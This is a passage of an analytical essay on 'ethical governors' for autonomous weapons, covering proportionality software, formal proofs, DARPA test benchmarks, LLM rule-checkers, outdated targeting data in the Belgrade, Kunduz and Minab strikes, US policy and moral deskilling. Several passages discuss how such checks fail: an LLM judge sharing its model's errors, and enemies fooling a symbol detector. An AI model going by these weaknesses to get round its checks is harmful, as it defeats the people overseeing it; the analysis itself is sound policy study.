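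Zurek and colleagues include the threshold t so that the software considers only results with a reasonable chance of happening. If someone set t at 15 percent, the software would ignore the 10 percent chance of killing the family and treat the missile as harmless. No fact about the truck or the farmhouse determines whether a 10 percent chance of four deaths is too small to count.

The Article 57(3) test did not apply here because there was only one target. If there had been a second truck in an empty quarry, somebody would have had to decide how close two scores must be to count as "similar". The 2023 formula requires exactly equal scores, so it would not compare a truck worth 54 points with one worth 53.9.

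### What the commander still does

In the design by Zurek and colleagues, the commander decides which tests to delegate. A commander might judge proportionality personally and use the software only to look for the least harmful way to attack. But the commander remains legally responsible for the attack, and has to know how reliable the system is, roughly how it will behave, and how the enemy might try to defeat it.

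Zurek and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardest part is scoring the results. All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is less clear whether a museum full of art should count for more than a hotel with guests in it. They consider leaving the scores to a commander or having software produce them. Even if software produces them, they say, human judgment has an indirect influence, because people either write the formula or label the training data.

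The framework therefore makes the governor's judgments more detailed but does not remove the need for them. Arkin's operator entered a single necessity score for each target, whereas Zurek's software can calculate a separate score for every predicted result. Separate scores should handle new situations better, but they also make the judgments harder to find. A commander can question a necessity score of 5 but may never meet the people who scored thousands of imaginary attacks.

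### Weapons that only hold back

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a much simpler design in *AI in Weapons* (2018). Their "minimally-just" weapon would carry software that stops an attack when it recognizes a protected symbol such as the red cross, a protected site, or a signal of surrender. The software would not choose targets or decide how many civilian deaths were acceptable. They contrast this weapon with "maximally-just" designs, which try to make all the legal and moral assessments that an attack requires.

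Giving up on weighing has large advantages. Nobody has to agree on p or put a value on a truck. A red cross on a white background is also much easier to recognize than a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities, because its designers meant it to be recognizable from a distance. Surrender is harder to recognize, but an army could start with the symbols. It could also add the software to a missile that a soldier aims. The soldier would still use judgment, and the software would catch some mistakes.

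Most civilians do not wear a symbol, so the software would not protect the family in the farmhouse or a wounded man in an unmarked car. Whoever launches the weapon still has to decide whether the attack is lawful, so this design removes very little of the need for human judgment.

An enemy could exploit such a weapon by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. The laws of war forbid this, but a missile that always turned away from the symbol would still spare the truck. An enemy might also find patterns that the software mistakes for the symbol. Scholz and Galliott considered both kinds of deception and still thought that armies had a moral duty to adopt the design. They have a good case while such tricks are rare, because the army loses only a chance to strike and can send someone to take a closer look.

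If enemy abuse of the ambulance symbol became common, commanders would want a way to switch the software off, which would leave real ambulances without its protection. Someone would then have to judge when the enemy was abusing the symbol. Commanders might also fire into more dangerous places because they trusted the software to catch their mistakes, so a device that can only prevent attacks could still lead to more deaths.

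### Governors outside war and formal proofs

In 2017, Jaeeun Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so a caregiver may mistake the patient for cold or indifferent. Their robot watches the two of them and intervenes under set rules, for example when one of them starts shouting. It can wrongly interrupt a husband who raises his voice because his wife is hard of hearing, but that would do little damage, so its rules can be much cruder than a lethal robot's.

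Sean Welsh's *Ethics and Security Automata* (2017) extended the approach to more moral theories than Arkin used. The added theories could fill gaps in the law, but they also create conflicts that someone has to settle. For example, a rule against killing innocent people conflicts with a rule to save as many lives as possible whenever killing one innocent person would save five.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an "ethics enforcer" that wraps around an autonomous system and keeps its behavior within set bounds, much as Arkin's governor does. Its developers use a method for getting social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules from people. They also made the rules easy to change, which helps when those people have overlooked something.

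Other researchers have tried to prove that a machine will obey its rules. In 2016, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues used model checking, in which a program examines every state a piece of software can reach. They showed that a planner for a pilotless aircraft would choose a plan that broke one of its listed ethical rules only if no better plan was available.

This is stronger evidence than a few simulated missions can give, and the method could detect some of the faults in Arkin's design. For example, a model checker could find the flaw in the prototype's override by searching for any state in which the weapon is enabled after someone has ordered it to stop.

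A proof of this kind shows that the machine's actions satisfy C, the constraints people have written. The proof would succeed even if C lacked a necessary rule. For example, a checker could prove that Arkin's drone obeys all three of its printed prohibitions, even though those prohibitions would let it fire on the mourners once they had left the cemetery. Similarly, a programmer who copied the 2023 proportionality formula could get a valid proof that the software follows it, but the software would apply the law backwards.

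The proof also takes the robot's description of the world as given. It can show that the drone never fires when its memory records "the target is near a hospital" as true, but not that the drone will record this whenever the target is near a hospital.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

Another approach is to test how a machine behaves, whatever rules it contains. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the ASIMOV program to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to deal with it. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations, including the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". As of December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published results for the program as a whole.

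ASIMOV seems to have produced one test, described in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The team thanks DARPA for funding and includes people from Kitware and the simulation company Duality, which had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV (Duality AI, 2025).

Diller and colleagues broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a simulator can measure. They then sent a simulated drone to find and mark military objects, such as a mobile radar, in 215 situations. The number of civilians and how close they were varied between situations, among other things. The drone was good at telling military objects from civilians and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets with bystanders nearby, even in the easier situations. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

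This result is useful because it separates recognizing civilians from taking them into account. The drone would have looked safe if only its perception had been tested.

However, the scores still depend on people's choices. In one example, the difficulty of spotting a vehicle depends on the rain, the fog, the drone's altitude and the time of day. People decide how much fog makes the task as hard as a given amount of rain, and they count detecting the vehicle in half of the camera frames as success. The whole test is rated only as difficult as its easiest factor, so a drone that finds a truck in the thickest fog on a dry day scores only 10 out of 100. These factors also measure only how hard it is to see, whereas a commander who has to choose between a truck and a family faces a difficult decision even in perfect weather.

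A system's score can also rise when it fails part of a test. In a worked example, a system that passes every part scores 30. If it fails the easiest part, its score rises to 50, because the software averages only over runs and takes the lowest difficulty among the parts that were passed. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to about 67 percent, but a buyer who looked only at the score would be misled.

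In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass of the University of New South Wales tried to reduce the human part of such tests. They looked for a way to calculate, from the simulation data alone, how much weight to give to protecting one's own troops and to proportionality. Roughly, a factor gets more weight if its scores vary in a way that helps to tell the options apart. The work had US defense funding, though the paper does not mention ASIMOV.

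Akay and colleagues tried this method on two invented scenarios. With weights from the data alone, the first scored higher, 9.94 to 8.92. When they added an expert's expectations, the second scored higher, 9.86 to 4.77. They take this to show how important human judgment is. It does show that the ranking depended on whether they included the expert's expectations, but they did not ask the expert how much each factor mattered. The method gave proportionality 93 percent of the weight because the data departed further from the expert's expectations on that factor.

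Calculating importance from variation has a more basic problem. Akay and colleagues note that if casualties are high in every scenario, they vary little and should therefore get less weight. That makes sense for choosing between attacks that would all kill the same number of people, but it does not help in deciding whether to attack at all, because deaths would count least when no option avoided them.

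### Language models that read the rules

Arkin's programmers had to turn "do not attack cultural property" into a logical form, but a language model can read the sentence as it stands. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a simulated military checkpoint. When someone gives an order, the software retrieves the three most relevant rules from a database and passes them to a language model, which decides what to do. If an officer orders every drone to the east gate, for example, the model can refuse because a rule requires at least one at each gate. A second check, called JudgeLLM, compares the decision with the rules.

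The best of four small models passed every test and took 4.17 seconds on average, on a computer without a graphics processor. The tests covered tasks such as guarding gates and replacing a drone with a low battery, and none required the model to weigh civilian lives. The design finds rules partly by matching words, so an order to "hit the clinic" might not bring up a rule about "medical facilities". JudgeLLM is also the same model as the one it checks, with different instructions, so it may repeat that model's mistake.

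Other designers combine language models with stricter checks, but somebody still has to write good rules. Kekatos (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, uses separate monitors for where something happens, what happened before it, and what a message means, and combines their verdicts before a military staff agent may act. This method suits rules about distances and sequences, which a program can check exactly. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose attaching legal clauses to AI agents and evaluating the clauses each time an agent acts, with an identified person or organization behind every agent.

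A model can also write rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a language model invents a situation that challenges one of a robot's rules, then amends the rule to cover it. This automates the search for exceptions, which McDowell thought would never end. The invented situation then becomes a question in the paper's set of tests, which is also called ASIMOV but is unrelated to DARPA's program. If the model has misjudged the situation, the rule and the test may contain the same mistake.

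Models answer most questions about the written law correctly. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. The best models, which are now old, got 95.4 percent right, and the worst in the published ranking got 81.1 percent. But one sample question describes an attack on an important target that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to weigh competing values, and they recommend a separate checker that refers uncertain cases to a person.

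Li and colleagues tested five language models on the harder task of judging whether a proposed attack was lawful, using 27 cases that human experts had already assessed. Without guidance, the models agreed with the experts 71.1 percent of the time on average and wrongly judged 20 percent of the lawful decisions to be unlawful. With a checklist written by military lawyers, agreement rose to 88.9 percent and this error rate fell to 6.2 percent. The checklist made a large difference, though the sample is small and newer models may need less help.

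The models in that experiment did not need a programmer to write a logical form for every constraint, a real advance on Arkin's prototype. But they did better when experts told them what to look for, and the researchers could measure the improvement only because other people had already decided which answers were right. Drinkall similarly argues that benchmarks can reveal a model's tendencies but cannot settle what lawful military action is. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states should have to demonstrate, in a way others can verify, that their AI targeting tools comply with the law. To do this for proportionality, a state would first have to say how much civilian harm it considers excessive.

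## What human work would keep the rules correct?

Arkin's group put the laws of war in the governor's long-term memory because such laws are "not likely to change over time", which is a reasonable assumption for a prototype. But the software also needs facts and numbers to apply those laws, and some of these go out of date within a week.

Even the law is less stable than the quotation suggests. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which changed the list of forbidden weapons for their armies. A country can also change its reading of the law while the treaties stay the same. The 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. A revision in July 2023 accepted such a presumption. If American lawyers had approved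 a governor's treatment of doubtful cases in 2016, someone would have had to review it again after the revision.

### What goes out of date

Arkin's design needs at least seven kinds of input that people have to supply and maintain. Armies already produce most of them for other purposes.

| Input | Who supplies it today | How it goes out of date | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal constraints | Governments that sign treaties, and military lawyers who interpret them | A state joins or leaves a treaty, or its lawyers revise their reading | Lawyers, if they know what the software contains |
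| Rules of engagement | Commanders, with legal advice | A ceasefire begins, or the mission changes | The commander's staff |
| Necessity scores | Intelligence and targeting staff, who rank targets | The enemy abandons a position, or the commander's plan changes | Analysts and planners |
| Collateral damage table | Political leaders and senior commanders, who limit expected civilian deaths | Leaders change how many deaths they will accept | People at headquarters, since armies usually keep the limits secret |
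| Certainty thresholds | Usually nobody sets a number; commanders judge whether an identification is good enough | Families return to an area, or the enemy disguises its vehicles differently | Anyone who compares the software's identifications with what was really there |
| Maps of protected sites | Intelligence agencies, with coordinates from aid organizations | A school opens, or a clinic moves | Residents, aid workers, and analysts with new images |
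| Weapon data | Manufacturers and military test ranges | The army changes a fuse or a warhead | Teams that inspect the damage after strikes |

One event can make several of these wrong at once. If the front line moves past a village, the bridge there may lose its military value, families may come home, and the school may reopen. The necessity score, the certainty threshold and the map would all need updating, possibly by three different offices.

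Arkin's record for a constraint has no field for when someone last checked the rule or who should check it next. A programmer could easily add both, and could make the governor hold fire whenever an entry was too old. Someone would still have to set the age limit according to what the rule protects, since a field hospital may move tomorrow and a cathedral will probably be in the same place in ten years.

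Mistakes that make a robot too cautious are fairly easy to find. A commander whose drone does not attack a convoy will ask why, and the governor can report which constraint blocked the shot. A mistake that makes a robot too permissive looks like a successful attack. If the robot hits a clinic, the people who know it was a clinic are outside the army, and some of them may be dead. An army will therefore tend to correct the mistakes that obstruct it but miss those that kill civilians, unless it pays people to look for them.

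### Strikes on the wrong building

None of the weapons in the following cases carried a governor, but the people who launched them relied on the same kinds of data.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. An intelligence officer had tried to locate the agency from its street address and had picked the wrong building. The military's databases should have exposed the mistake, but none of them had the correct location for the embassy, which had moved there in 1996. According to TRT World, CIA director George Tenet cited neglected database maintenance.

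Several offices had reviewed the target. But according to the American explanation quoted by the committee that examined the campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor, the last reviews were circular because they only checked the coordinates against what an analyst had already put in the database. Three checks against the same wrong record are about as useful as one. Arkin's governor can fail in the same way when it takes its "second opinion" from the map that the rest of the robot uses.

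The committee thought it wrong to blame the bomber's crew, who had received the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. That is fair to them, but it points to a problem with Arkin's responsibility advisor, because the operator who accepts responsibility for a mission has no practical way to check whether the map that the mission's rules rely on is right.

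The army had the right information before an American gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people. The aid organization had sent the hospital's coordinates a few days earlier, and headquarters had the building on its list of protected places. But the crew had taken off early without loading the list, and their data link failed during the flight. When they entered their target's coordinates, their sensors pointed at an empty field, so they looked for a nearby building that fit the description and settled on the hospital. They sent its position to headquarters about a minute before they fired, and nobody there compared it with the list in time.

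A governor without the list would have behaved like the crew. It would be safer if the weapon could not arm until it had received a current list, but a commander whose troops were under fire would then want a way to bypass that restriction.

The most recent and worst of the three cases occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, when a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while some earlier reports gave 175 dead. Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had apparently generated the coordinates from old data supplied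 by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Reuters (2026) got a similar account from two sources of its own.

The school had apparently once been part of a larger military site, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Anyone who checked could have seen the change. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had had separate entrances since 2015 or 2016, and that Google Earth showed a play area by 2017. The record the army relied on had therefore been wrong for about nine years before anyone died because of it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of such old data as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

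Later reports make the case more useful for judging a governor. In a CNN report republished by the Californian television station KEYT, sources said that senior commanders rushing to supply targets had, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the software officers use to develop targets. Another intelligence tool had picked up the change at the site, but the update never reached the targeting database.

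So the army already had something like the expiry date that Arkin's constraints lack, and people proceeded despite it. A governor could turn the warning into a block, but if commanders badly needed the target, someone could enter today's date without looking at a new image. The block would help more if the software also required a copy of the image and the name of the analyst who had looked at it, since a false entry would then be easier to trace.

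These accounts rely mostly on anonymous officials, and O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November 2026. Still, several news organizations agree that the data was old, and no one has offered a better explanation of why a missile accurate enough to hit a chosen building hit a school.

The pace of the campaign left little time for checking. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using an AI-enabled targeting platform called the Maven Smart System. If a proper check takes an analyst one hour, checking 1,000 targets in a day requires about 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An army can do much of this checking before a war, because it draws up target lists in peacetime. But the number of targets struck reached 13,000 within a month, and software that proposes targets faster creates more work for the people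 who verify them.

### Limits that rise during a war

The collateral damage table can also change because the people in charge decide to accept more civilian deaths, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The best-documented example comes from a New York Times investigation of December 2024, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military's leaders let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk five, and only rarely ten or more. The next day, an order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and two days later the leaders lifted that cap. They tightened some of the rules in November. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

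Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in April 2024 that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. His sources were anonymous intelligence officers, and the military disputed parts of his account, but the figure of 20 matches a later investigation.

American limits have changed too. In 2016, USA Today reported that commanders fighting the Islamic State could approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians in some areas, where the limits had been much tighter. Current and former officials told Allam (*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, 2026) that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

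With a governor, a change like the Israeli one would take a few keystrokes. Human officers who had worked for years with a limit of five might hesitate at 20, and some would probably stay well below it, but robots would apply the new limit on their next flight. Arkin's two-person rule for changing the stored laws of war would not prevent this, because a general who wants a higher limit can easily find a second person to approve it.

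Maintaining the table therefore has to involve more than preventing typing errors. The software could record who raised a limit and why, and restore the old figure after a week unless someone renewed the decision. An army could also send every increase to lawyers outside the chain of command. These measures would stop an emergency limit from becoming the normal one unnoticed, but they would not settle which number is right, since experts disagree widely about that.

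### Who does the checking

Armies have several institutions that could keep a governor's inputs correct. The lawyers who review new weapons would act first. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the law would forbid a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances, and the United States carries out its own reviews. The lawyers could find faults in a governor's code, such as the convoy routine's failure to test the smaller missile. But they review the weapon before anyone enters the data for a mission, so they could not catch a later mistake, such as a targeting officer giving an abandoned tank a necessity score of 5.

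Once a war starts, the work passes to legal advisers, whom Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make available to their commanders. A lawyer at headquarters can question a rule of engagement or ask when somebody last looked at a building. These questions help only if commanders listen. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has fired the military's top lawyers and spent more than a year cutting its measures to prevent civilian casualties.

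After a strike, investigators can trace an error to its source. The Kunduz inquiry found that the list was missing and the data link had failed, both of which an army can fix. An inquiry kept inside the Pentagon may still lead to repairs, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He said that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

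The United States tried to make such checks routine. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives for preventing and responding to civilian harm. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, hired specialists in the regional commands and began building a shared data platform. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, according to an evaluation published in May 2026 (DoD Inspector General, 2026). Also in February 2025, senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department's offices stopped funding the data platform, stopped holding steering meetings and lost or reassigned many of the specialists.

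Even a government that wants this work done can be slow to organize it, and some of the trouble began before 2025. Fifteen offices had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for completing the plan's actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out.

The center, however, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which oversees the war in Iran, went from ten people to one.

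The Pentagon's inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security published an analysis concluding that the department is already breaking both the policy and the law. The department's policy chief partly agreed with the inspector general's recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

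Losing the data platform directly affects a governor. The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the day the evaluation became public, the top commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. If the army cannot find out how many civilians died, Arkin's ethical adaptor has no reliable count to compare with its forecast, so its guilt value may stay at zero after a massacre.

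After an airstrike that went wrong, the Pentagon was moving to restore as many as half of the roles Hegseth had cut, according to a report in The Atlantic cited in Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026). It is unclear how many of these roles concern civilian harm.

Software could take over part of the work. The center's remaining staff have been developing an AI assistant to speed up their assessments, and a program could compare new satellite images with a target list every night and flag buildings that have changed. Before Minab, a tool had detected the change, but this did not lead to a correction. Correcting the list requires someone with the time to follow up a warning and the authority to remove a target. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

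### What governments require of human judgment

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, the people who authorize or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions.

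The directive does not say what level of judgment is appropriate or require people to exercise it at the moment of attack. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Its author prefers the term "human judgment" to a human "in the loop" because people exercise this judgment when they authorize force, before anyone deploys the weapon. On this reading, Arkin's robot could satisfy the policy if a commander carefully approved its mission. Critics who think the law demands discretion during the fighting would consider that far too little.

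The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes mines and unguided munitions, and requires rigorous hardware and software checks for the weapons it covers. Those checks would test whether a governor applied its table correctly, but they would be much less likely to reveal that someone had since changed the table or that a school had opened inside a kill zone.

The policy itself is a rule that people have to keep current. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or curtailed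 commanders' ability to use their judgment. In July, Just Security published a proposal to tighten the directive's definitions and leave most of the rest alone. Those definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft also says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise ultimate human responsibility for the use of force. If the bill became law, the Defense Department could no longer remove the human judgment requirement by rewriting its own directive, but the requirement's wording would be no more precise.

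Other governments word the requirement differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three wordings used by Australia's coalition partners. Britain calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2025 working draft from the UN talks in Geneva combined elements of these in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and suggested limits on a weapon's targets, where it may operate and for how long. Those limits are more useful than the phrase because they leave less time for the commander's information to become wrong. As of December 2026, they are not binding.

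### Would the skill last?

All of these arrangements depend on people who can still judge well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor doubts that people would keep this ability. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she describes moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment in people who no longer have the chance to use it. She compares it to the loss of skill among machinists when automatic tools took over their skilled work.

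Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire moral judgment by practice. A young officer decides whether to fire, sees what happens, hears what more experienced officers think, and gradually learns which details matter. If robots make these decisions, fewer officers get the practice. People still have to write the robots' rules, set their limits and notice when they go wrong. The army would recruit those people from the same officers, so a colonel who fills in a collateral damage table in 2050 may never have had to decide on a strike.

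If she is right, early trials would look reassuring, because the people supervising the first robots would have learned their judgment before the robots arrived. The loss of judgment would show only after they had retired, when the army might no longer have anyone able to teach it.

No study seems to have measured this in soldiers who use autonomous weapons, and the nearest evidence comes from other professions. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots' hand flying was slightly weaker but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation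 flew seemed to keep these abilities better.

That pattern is worrying for supervisors of a governor, whose work is almost entirely mental. Recognizing that an instrument has failed is much like recognizing that a map is wrong. But the experiment had few participants and compared pilots with one another at a single time, so it cannot show how much ability any of them had lost.

A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology did compare doctors' results before and after AI was introduced. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The study covers only examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced,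 and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

This is a fall of about a fifth among experienced doctors within months, faster than most people would have guessed. But the study was observational, and chance or differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired. The researchers did not test whether the doctors recovered after a few weeks without the AI.

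Finding an adenoma takes attention and perception, so the result applies best to an analyst who looks for changes in images or an operator who watches what a drone is about to attack. It applies less well to deciding how many deaths would be acceptable in destroying a bridge. Officers may have less skill to lose in such decisions, since they disagree widely and rarely learn whether they were right. But without clear feedback, nobody would have a figure like the detection rate that could show a decline.

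One reply to Vallor is that armies can train people for decisions they seldom make. Most soldiers spend most of their careers in peacetime and already learn much of their judgment in exercises. Airlines make pilots use simulators to rehearse for engine failures that few of them will experience in flight. An army could give officers difficult targeting cases every month, with the software switched off, and have them defend their answers to a lawyer and a veteran. Warner and colleagues' results in Iraq suggest that even a short discussion led by a unit's own officers can change what soldiers report about their conduct.

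Training of this sort would preserve some abilities better than others. A simulator can show a pilot that the engine has failed and that the landing was too fast, and an instructor can tell an officer that she overlooked a recent image of a playground. But if she accepts ten civilian deaths where the instructor would accept four, the exercise cannot show which of them is right, though it can get her used to asking where a number came from. Vallor herself allows that technology could improve moral skill, and operators might learn something from a governor that explained every block if they read the explanations.

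Lawyers could also preserve some of the judgment, because they keep records of past cases and teach the next generation from them. But a lawyer also needs to know what a village looks like from the air and how a frightened platoon describes it over the radio. If everyone who had fought without robots had left the army, its lawyers would have to rely on increasingly old accounts of these things.

A more limited governor would need less of this skill. A careful clerk can keep an accurate list of hospitals and routinely check it, which is what a ban on attacking them requires. To prevent the errors in Belgrade, Kunduz and Minab, someone needed to compare the target with a correct, recent record and be able to stop the attack, but did not need to weigh lives or have practical wisdom. Vallor's worry applies much more to any rule that may need an exception, and to a governor that permits civilian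 deaths, because its supervisors have to judge whether its limits still make sense.

An army could test whether it was losing that ability. It could give each year's officers the same cases, mixed with new ones, before they saw the software's answers, and count how often they noticed an outdated map or a rule that protected the wrong people. The tests would have to start before the robots took over the decisions, to provide a baseline for later scores.
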